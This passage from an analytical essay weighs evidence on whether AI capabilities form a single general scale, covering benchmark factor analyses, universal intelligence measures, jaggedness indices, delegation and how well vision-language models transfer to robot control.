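Much of the pattern survives each adjustment, so size or date alone does not produce it. The adjustments may also remove too much. Zhu notes that later models benefit from better data, algorithms and training, so a trend over time includes real progress, some of which could well be transfer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that unadjusted figures can overstate the correlation, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing models across a long period therefore makes benchmarks look more alike than they are among current models.

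Another result in Kearns is weaker evidence against a single factor than it seems. One factor held 72% of the shared variance in a plain analysis, but when the analysis controlled for model size, the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns got almost the same split without controlling for size, by putting the scores on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The change of scale, rather than the control for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of factors also varies with the rule for counting them. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60.

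Shared training data could also produce correlations. Krakauer observes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers know the popular benchmarks and train with them in mind. AI companies have a strong incentive to prepare their models for each benchmark, whereas a random sample of people would not be coached for every subtest of an intelligence test.

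That alone could produce a general factor. Suppose each developer buys practice material for five tests in proportion to its budget, and practice for one test never helps with another. If budgets explain 70% of the variance in models' scores on each test, the tests will correlate at 0.7 and the first component will account for 76% of the total variance. These correlations would be identical to those in the earlier example, even though nothing transfers between tests.

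### Bundles or one environment at a time

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that models become good at what they practise and aren't accumulating a single *g*. Much of this practice is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The task and the software that checks the result are together called an environment. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds environments and describes each one as a week of an engineer's work to patch a single failure seen in a leading model. He also quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang: "We used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale".

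Reed attributes coding's lead to the available data. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice rather than records of the steps. A model's training data can include a great deal about closing a funding round without any record of how someone closed one. If Reed is right, progress in coding is weak evidence about tasks that lack such records, and developers will have to collect them by putting models to work in the economy.

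The evidence for this is thin, consisting largely of a supplier's account of its own product and remarks by people in the industry. Reed warns that his essay contains bombastic claims. Companies might also buy environments when transfer is real but weak, because direct practice produces a saleable product sooner.

The older pattern of skills improving together does not prove transfer either. A larger model trained on more text got better at translation, arithmetic and summarising, but the text contained examples of all three, so each skill may have improved through its own examples. If so, the difference now is that developers have to build practice material that used to come with the text.

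Reed concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate this by now. Gains on tasks nobody trained for would demonstrate it. If training on programming made a model better at planning deliveries, and its developer had no delivery environments, that would be strong evidence against the piecemeal account.

Besides the picture puzzles, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted two other psychological tests. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens, and in the other, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Developers are unlikely to have built practice environments for these versions, yet the ten models' combined score on all the tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. The correlation should have been lower if models acquired abilities strictly one environment at a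 time. Its cause is still unclear, because the stronger models may also be larger, and card sorting has long been in the psychology literature that models are trained on.

### Isolating gains on untrained tasks

Among the factor analyses, Zhu's study comes closest to a transfer test. It predicts the models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, three factors predicted better than one general index, by about 4% of the variance in scores. This advantage appeared with the linear methods that fitted best but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The same four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

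Zhu hid one column of the table, the scores on a single benchmark, and developers may well have trained their models for that benchmark. Predicting the hidden scores accurately would show that scores move together, which is already widely accepted. Zhu describes a harder test, which the study did not run, where all four work benchmarks are hidden at once, but this would still test whether scores can be predicted, not whether ability transfers.

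To isolate transfer from mathematics and code to a target task such as delivery planning, researchers have to control the training. They would randomly assign identical copies of one model to three groups. The first practises mathematics and code. The second gets the same amount of practice, in the same format, on material unrelated to the target task, to account for the benefits of training longer or learning how to lay out an answer. The third practises delivery planning itself. People who had no part in the training then write new delivery problems and keep them secret until the test, and the researchers search the training data for anything similar.

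Suppose the comparison group solves 42% of the new problems, the mathematics group 46% and the group with direct practice 62%. Practice in mathematics then produces (46 − 42) ÷ (62 − 42) = 20% of the gain from direct practice. A ratio near zero would support Reed, and a ratio near one would mean developers could stop buying delivery environments.

A single pair of tasks might be unusually similar or different, so the researchers should sort the environments into families such as coding, law, logistics and design. They would train on all but one family, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each family. Plotting the ratio against how similar the left-out family is to the others would show how quickly transfer declines as similarity falls. They would also need robot trials to cover embodied tasks.

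Outside researchers can do this with small, openly available models. Only developers can do it with the largest models, because nobody else knows what those models were trained on.

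## Arguments for and against ranking minds on one scale

A general factor describes only the people or models that took the tests, so ranking minds in general requires a definition that doesn't depend on a sample. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into a formula that gives every agent one score. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard.

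### Universal intelligence

universal intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. An environment, μ, gives the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward, given its actions so far. The reward defines the goal, so winning at chess and plugging in a cable are different environments. V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

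K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the choice of "reference machine", much as an ordinary program's length depends on the programming language. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of K(μ).

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is best. They point out that intelligence tests also reward a preference for simplicity. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58.

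The formula ranks familiar cases sensibly. It gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score because Deep Blue can only play chess. It gives a higher score to a crude program that records which actions tend to bring reward, because many environments contain some regularity that such a program can exploit.

The definition also covers embodied tasks, since an environment can be a simulated cable and socket. But it treats sensors and actuators as channels for signals, and every agent tested in an environment has the same channels. A high score therefore indicates how well an agent would use a body but doesn't show whether it has one.

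### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a Planner and a Fitter. The program lengths below are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented environment | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 | Planner's reward | Fitter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a number sequence | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Scheduling deliveries | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 |
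| Plugging in a cable | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The Planner scores 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.8 ÷ 8 + 0.1 ÷ 16 = 0.33, and the Fitter scores 0.27. Machine 2 has built-in commands for contact and friction, so its description of the cable is short and its description of the number sequence is longer. The Planner now scores 0.18 and the Fitter 0.33, so the ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

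Legg and Hutter note that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This makes the choice of machine unimportant for many purposes, but a two-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of four, and a 20-bit difference by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious this problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. The proof gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does what the favoured agent would do, but permanently stops giving rewards after the first deviation. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

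In the measure's defence, Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. They knew of no principled way to pick a natural machine, though one would help a great deal. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must also be chosen.

Simplicity is also a strange basis for deciding which tasks matter. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about the information in a dozen typed characters, so on any ordinary machine a realistic building site would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to performance in many environments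 but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. That seems right for forecasting, because someone who wants to know whether a system can build a battery factory can take the weights from the jobs the factory requires.

Another drawback of the score is that a computer can only approach its exact value in the limit, so any usable test has to approximate it, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

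### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept nearly the same informal definition but reject a single total score. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They argue that any single score is arbitrary because there is no correct way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments. If one model of intelligence gives a system 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

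The linear model places AI on a line running from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. Critics object that the point marked as human level keeps moving. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once machines had mastered it. That point also reflects what one species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea.

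Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", terms that describe similarity to people rather than rank. A strange intelligence can combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, because it works differently inside. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, which weakens the critics' argument that such errors prove the classifiers understand nothing.

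This argument implies that one absurd mistake isn't good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, nor is an excellent IQ test score good evidence that it has broad abilities.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. People's scores on different cognitive tests tend to correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, which is strong evidence against his claim. When abilities rise and fall together, most reasonable weightings produce nearly the same ranking, so arbitrary weights do little harm. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept part of this when they say that a single scale discards a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Benchmarks taken at a computer correlate well across AI models, so one number may serve for those. Whether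 it would also serve for the rest of the factory's jobs is an empirical question.

### Speed of learning in place of breadth

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that not even people are general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers now beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they can't do.

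Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, but a forecast with a deadline depends more on the second.

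Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as a different goal for AI research. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills. These include physical skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues criticise one of Hassabis's definitions of AGI for apparently leaving out locomotion.

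One group of researchers expects specialized AI systems to outperform general ones, and writes that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method works best on every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, and useful tasks are a small and probably related subset, so it doesn't rule out one system that is good at all of them. Their stronger argument in practice is that when one network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make each other worse, although tasks with a shared structure can also help each other.

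A ranking by learning speed still requires weighting the tasks. Suppose system X takes 2 days to learn delivery planning and 60 days to learn cable fitting, while system Y takes 10 and 20. Y is faster on average, at 15 days to X's 31. But X is five times as fast as Y at planning, and Y is three times as fast as X at fitting, so averaging the speed ratios puts X ahead. Goldfeder and colleagues also limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility" but don't define the word. A robot can practise only as fast as its arm moves, so a ranking by days may differ from a ranking by attempts.

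### Capability and generality as separate measures

A system can be broad without being strong, such as an assistant that does every simple errand and nothing difficult. To measure the two qualities separately, a researcher can put tasks in order of difficulty and plot the share that a system solves at each level. *Capability* is the area under this curve. *Generality* depends on how consistently the system solves the easier tasks before it fails at the harder ones, and the calculation goes through a quantity called spread:

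spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved tasks − capability))

generality = 1 ÷ spread

The average is taken over the same number of tasks at each level of difficulty. If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the average difficulty of the tasks it solves is exactly half its capability, so its spread is zero and its generality has no upper limit. Four invented systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show how the measures differ.

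| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2, nothing harder | 2 | 0 | unlimited |
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | unlimited |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Everything up to difficulty 4, half of the rest | 7 | 3 | 0.33 |

The last system is the most capable, but it fails at some tasks of difficulty 4.5 that the system in the second row solves. But when two systems both have a spread of zero, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. A single scale then loses no information, and anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict which systems will succeed.

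The measure needs a single scale of difficulty for all the tasks, which is hard to find when they include both proving theorems and plugging in cables. If difficulty means the effort a person needs, plugging in a cable is easy, and a text model that proves theorems looks very uneven. If it means how often AI systems fail, plugging in a cable ranks as harder, and the same model looks much more general. The choice of difficulty scale therefore matters as much as the weights do in Legg and Hutter's formula.

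### Putting a number on jaggedness

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell describes AI systems that excel at some problems and fail at similar ones. In people, one skill often predicts related skills, but in AI systems it may not. She cites tests in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In a question about how many kiwis someone picks, for example, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, which doesn't affect the count. The models did substantially worse on the altered problems.

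Particular failures of this kind don't last long. The post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 succeeded at the same request. The author replied that the sharp drop in ability from one task to the next was surprising, whatever the task. A list of failures can't show how uneven a model's abilities are, so researchers need to measure that unevenness across a whole set of tasks.

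Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a *jaggedness index* in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. They cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. It is zero when the result is the same on every task, whether that is above or below the human average.

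They illustrate the method with two older Google models and two tests (a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles). The last row of the table below applies the same arithmetic to a model that answers every question correctly.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
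| Perfect scores | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

The newer model scores higher on both tests and is less jagged. The drop in jaggedness is partly an effect of the tests, because the mathematics score was already close to its maximum and had little room to rise. Even perfect answers don't bring the index to zero.

Adding a task can change the results more than a new generation of models does. If Gemini 3 Pro also took an embodied test and got the minimum of −3, its average would fall from 1.38 to −0.08 and its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19. Morris and colleagues measure the model alone but suggest separately measuring the system around it, with its tools and interface. They also treat the lowest level of ability across tasks, the "floor", as the mark of generality. For a factory, the floor is often more informative than the average, since good drawings don't make up for a missing grid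 connection.

### When one system is better at everything

None of this matters if one system is at least as good as another on every task and better on some, because any set of positive weights then ranks the first higher. In the example of the Planner and the Fitter, raising the Planner's reward on the cable from 0.1 to 0.95 puts it ahead on every reference machine.

One thing can be larger than another even though size can be measured in many ways. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make this point as a joke in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. They "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human, since "larger" might refer to height, weight, volume or infinitely many other measures. But a lorry is larger than a person on every measure anyone cares about. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* applies the same reasoning to AI. It defines AGI as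 the point at which nobody can identify any way in which AI is less capable than people, however many dimensions ability has.

This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons between minds are meaningless, but it requires a limited set of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any two agents that act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. Leaving out such contrived environments is reasonable. The harder problem is that dominance requires *every* remaining task, while predictions about AI usually cover only "almost every" task. If the exceptions include joining cables, the ranking again depends on how the tasks are weighted.

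*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that people don't beat chimpanzees at everything. It bases its argument on power instead, since people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. This is a serious reason to expect that a few advantages can outweigh many weaknesses. But people had hands and could act together when they gained this power, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning achieves without a body.

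Dominance fails when a task requires a body and the system has none. A language model, for example, can describe a cable joint but not make one. Connecting the model to a robot makes dominance possible again, but the claim then applies to the model and robot together, and only trials of the combination can support it.

Legal authority creates a different problem because it isn't an ability. If the list of tasks includes granting the factory's environmental permit, a mediocre official with the right post can do something a brilliant applicant can't, so the applicant doesn't dominate the official. Removing the task from the list restores dominance, but the ranking then no longer predicts whether the factory gets its permit.

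### Learning it, building it or hiring it

A low score on one dimension matters less if the system can work around it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. Tools can have a similar effect without any learning. One commenter on the post about intelligence graphs notes that ChatGPT couldn't reliably work out the result of a JavaScript program, but could once it had software to run it. A system can also pay someone else to do a task it does poorly.

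The substitution version of the single-axis claim relies on these routes, which people use all the time. But crediting an AI system with the skill of every electrician it could hire resembles another of Garfinkel and colleagues' joke arguments, that humans are already as large as anything can be because they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders. If hired skill counts for the system, a fair comparison has to count it for a person too, who can hire the same electrician and use the same AI.

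Delegation also requires its own abilities. A system has to notice that it is bad at something, and Mitchell writes that current systems lack a sense of when to be confident. It also has to recognise good work. Suppose 50 of a contractor's 1,000 cable joints are faulty and the system never rejects a sound one. If its checks catch 90% of the faults, 5 of the 955 joints it approves are faulty, or about 0.5%. If it knows little about cables and catches only 20%, 40 of the 990 it approves are faulty, or about 4%, which is close to the 5% that would be faulty with no inspection. So a system that delegates all the physical work still needs to know enough about cables to judge the results.

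Kenny Easwaran, who helped work out the argument in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, expects AI systems to learn to avoid what they do badly, as people turn on a light before entering a dark room. But he thinks a system attempting a really big project will still run into tasks it is very bad at. Building a factory is one such project, because the owner can't skip the permit or the grid connection.

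Some gaps also remain no matter how well the system delegates. To hire anyone, it needs the money and legal standing of a company director. Consent is even harder to obtain by hiring people. For example, an applicant may pay a consultant to write a permit application, but paying the official to approve it is a crime.

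## Robots trained from vision-language models

An AI system would have to turn its ability with language and images into movement before it could fit cables itself instead of hiring electricians. The usual approach is to train a vision-language model (VLM) further on robot data. The transfer version of the single-axis claim has a good chance of holding here, because the parameters that store what the model learned from text and pictures also help control the robot's arm.

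### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people use the older skills without noticing how hard they are. This explains why people misjudge the difficulty of these skills, but it doesn't show how long a machine needs to learn them, since a machine doesn't have to repeat evolution.

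Another explanation is a shortage of data. People have written down much of what they know, but hardly anyone records the joint angles and grip forces involved in hanging up a towel. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, note that robot data is orders of magnitude scarcer than the text and images used to build VLMs. It is also costly to collect and specific to one robot body. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had about 400 hours of recordings, the time a person is awake in 25 days, from the kind of wheeled, two-armed robot they wanted to control.

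Movement also needs fast feedback. A chess position doesn't change while the player thinks, but a bolt that slips from a gripper falls five centimetres in a tenth of a second. When Guo and colleagues used a general-purpose model to control a robot's movements directly, it took almost 10 seconds to generate 2 seconds of motion. Partly for speed, developers usually build robot policies from fairly small models rather than the most capable ones.

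### How a vision-language-action model works

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence, which also made π0.5. The model combines Gemma 3, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, with a smaller network that specialises in movement, called the action expert.

The robot data consists mostly of demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands, and someone adds an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

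maximise the average of log P(next movements | recent images, joint angles, instruction)

This training is imitation, so the policy learns what operators did, whether or not it worked. Developers therefore tend to keep only good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also used failures and clumsy attempts, but labelled each recording with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When they run the robot, they request quality 5 and no mistakes.

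The model also needs a way to output movements. Some policies write them as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text, but this is slow while the robot is running. Others use an action expert, which starts with random numbers and corrects them in a few steps until they form a plausible movement. This avoids predicting the average recorded movement, which would hit a jug if half the operators reached around it on the left and half on the right.

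π0.7 produces 50 movement targets at a time, or one second of motion on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new batch based on fresh images. This is closed-loop control, and it lets the robot correct a missed grasp within about half a second.

For long chores, π0.5 first writes a short subtask and then chooses movements to suit it. Black and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

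P(subtask and movement | images, command) = P(subtask | images, command) × P(movement | images, subtask)

Given the command "put the dishes in the sink", the model might write the subtask "pick up the plate". Its movements then depend on the images and that subtask, not on the original command. A model can learn a lot from web pages about which subtask comes next, but little about closing a gripper on the rim of a plate. Transfer from web data should therefore be stronger for choosing subtasks than for choosing movements.

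### Better models don't reliably make better policies

If ability carries over through shared parameters, a better VLM should make a better robot policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* by converting different VLMs into policies in the same simple way. They added one input token and a small network that turns the model's output for that token into movements, which together made up less than 1% of the parameters. They then retrained all the parameters on robot data. Every policy received one camera image and an instruction, but no joint angles. They tested nine openly available VLMs and variants of them, 24 models in total.

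The tests used three simulators. In Calvin, a policy attempts five tabletop tasks in a row, in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. For SimplerEnv, the policies learn from recordings of real robots and then pick up or stack objects in simulation. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks.

| Starting model | Parameters | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
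| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Paligemma-2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with the models' general ability, measured mostly by questions about images, including some on mathematics and science. The correlation was 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for Libero-Long. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

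The negative correlations don't show that general ability is harmful. With nine models at most, the true correlation for SimplerEnv could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. The measure of ability was also rough, because Paligemma and Kosmos had scores from only a few specialised tests, which Zhang and colleagues scaled down to compensate. Kosmos-2 ranked first because of one task, cube stacking, where it succeeded in 7 of 24 trials and most other models never did. On the remaining three tasks, Qwen3VL-8B averaged 78% and Kosmos-2 71%. Even so, a correlation as strong as Calvin's looks unlikely on either of the other robot tests.

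Pretraining itself helped a great deal. The next table gives Calvin scores for policies that started from random parameters, and for policies in which Zhang and colleagues froze one part of the VLM, so that it didn't change during robot training. The vision encoder turns images into numbers that the rest of the model can use, and the word embeddings do the same for words.

| Starting model | Standard method | Random parameters | Frozen vision encoder | Frozen word embeddings |
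|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 2.86 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 2.82 | 3.87 |
| Paligemma-1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 3.49 |

Paligemma-1 did worse with a frozen vision encoder than with no pretraining, apparently because visual features that are good for describing a picture are not good enough for guiding a robot arm.

Simulated images might have caused this, since VLMs learn mostly from photographs. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict movements from images of real robots, then built a policy from it with the vision encoder frozen. The SimplerEnv score rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when that extra training updated the vision encoder, but only to 28.0% when it updated just the language part. They conclude that vision is the main bottleneck. This experiment supports that conclusion better than freezing the word embeddings does, because those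 are only a small part of what handles language.

They also ran a nearly clean test of transfer by giving Qwen2.5VL extra training before turning it into a policy. Most of this training used questions about robots and space, such as which of two objects is nearer. Training on one set of questions improved the model's performance on similar questions by 60%, but its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.76. All seven variants scored below the original model, by 0.2% to 4.5%. The drops are small and come from one simulator, but if the training had helped movement in general, at least some scores should have risen.

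None of these experiments used a physical robot, and all but one of the nine original models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiments do not show whether a policy built from one of the largest models would do better.

### Unfamiliar homes and a new robot body

Physical Intelligence has found more transfer on real robots. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first phase of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks, and the rest came from other robots, the web and similar sources.

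The researchers then left out one source of training data at a time and tested each version in mock homes. Without data from other robots, which had taught it how to handle objects, π0.5 did much worse both at the chores and at picking up objects named in an instruction. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to the chores. But the model did worse when the instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot data, because the web data had taught it to recognize more kinds of objects.

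Ai and colleagues tested whether a skill could move to a different body. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry folding with those arms. They were longer and heavier than the arms in most of the recordings and had to handle the cloth differently. The policy did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts at operating the same arms. This is transfer of an embodied skill, but other robots had already demonstrated the folding.

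π0.7 also drew on general knowledge through generated images. A separate model, pretrained on web images and videos, generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy moves the robot to make the scene match. This helped with indirect requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". For the unfamiliar task of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person coached the robot one step at a time.

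Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own policies. For the chores in real homes, Black and colleagues scored each trial by the share of steps completed, so a robot that put away half the dishes got about 50% rather than zero, as it would under a success rate.

### When objects, positions or instructions change

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 policies in 270 simulated scenarios. All had trained on LIBERO, the collection of tasks that includes Libero-Long. Their average success rate was 32.9% on new examples of familiar kinds of task, and 7.2% when the objects, layouts, instructions or combinations of steps were of an unfamiliar kind. One policy with a reported 99.1% on LIBERO scored 8.0% overall. Each attempt was limited to 1.1 times the average number of steps a person needed, so some failures may only reflect slowness.

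π0.5 did far better than the average, with 64.1% on familiar kinds of task and 45.5% on unfamiliar ones. It has about 3 billion parameters but beat policies with 7 to 9 billion, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that its varied training data may be one reason. Low scores on this test are therefore not a fixed limit of the method.

Spatial tasks, such as finding an object by its position relative to another, were the hardest overall, at 13.0%. On unfamiliar tasks that combined several skills, nine of the 12 policies never succeeded.

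Xiao and colleagues tested physical disturbances one at a time on π0.5 and another policy, and the effects varied widely. The policies kept more than 90% of their normal performance when diffuse lighting changed, 68% when the target object was 20% larger, and 14% under the worst change to the robot's starting position. With eight disturbances at once, the 12 policies kept an average of 2.9%, though Xiao and colleagues had picked that combination because it was so damaging.

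Policies can also learn to ignore the instruction. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this to an imbalance in robot data, in which each recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction. A policy can then learn to predict the movement from the image alone. On LIBERO-PRO, a test that swaps the positions of objects or names a different object in the same scene, two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, scored 0% throughout. π0.5 scored up to 38% when the objects changed places, but no more than 1% when the instruction named a different object. Xu and colleagues trained their own policy to predict movements from images before adding language, and it averaged 27%.

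The familiar scenes in LIBERO-PRO may explain the gap between π0.5's scores of 45.5% and 1%. If every recording of a scene shows the same action, the policy may repeat that action regardless of the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 for this by asking it to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of its training data. It did much better than the company's earlier policies.

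### Meaning carries over better than movement

These results suggest that pretraining on text and images mainly helps a robot recognise objects and interpret requests, while skilled movement comes mainly from recordings of movement. Pretraining also makes movement easier to learn, since policies that started from random parameters did badly even at simple handling. The LIBERO-PRO results show that a policy can fail to use the meaning of an instruction even when it starts from a model that understands language.

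Guo and colleagues found that stronger VLMs controlled robots much better, even though none had been trained on robot data. The VLM chose steps such as moving the gripper a few centimetres, and ordinary software worked out the motion. Given one demonstration, GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 14.4% of the time in simulation, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra succeeded 73.6% of the time. π0.5, which had trained on the benchmark's own data, scored 46.0%. These results are good evidence that a VLM's ability to decide what to do carries over to a robot. They seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but they don't test transfer through further training of the same parameters. On real arms, Guo and colleagues' system with Gemini 3.8 Flash put a block in a basket in 9 of 10 trials but failed every trial of folding a cloth.

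More recordings can fix many of the failures in trained policies. Xiao and colleagues collected 5,200 successful demonstrations aimed at the weaknesses they had found and trained π0.5 on them. Its average success rate rose by 72.4 percentage points on six of the scenarios where all 12 policies had originally failed. Reed expects this kind of gain from direct practice. A robot in the battery factory might already be able to find the right socket from a wiring diagram, but its developer would probably still need recordings of connectors going into sockets. The T-shirt result suggests that some of those recordings could come from other robots.

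## General-purpose models moving robot arms without robot training

Under direct control, a general-purpose model chooses each movement target, with no robot policy in between. This is a harder test of transfer than using a vision-language-action model, because a model trained only on text, images and code has not learned from recordings of robot movements.

Until recently, general-purpose models could hardly control robot arms without robot training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which leading models completed at most 5.5% of simulated tabletop tasks when they chose the movements themselves. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outranked every robot policy on a public leaderboard.

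### One turn of the loop

Zhang and colleagues used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot with two arms. The model first receives an instruction, such as picking up the scissors, and a description of the robot's dimensions and reach. The same steps then repeat up to 100 times:

1. The software sends the model three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the current position of both grippers.
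2. The model answers with a target for one or both grippers. A complete target has seven numbers per arm: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper opens.
3. A program checks whether the arm can reach the target and calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there.
4. The arm moves.
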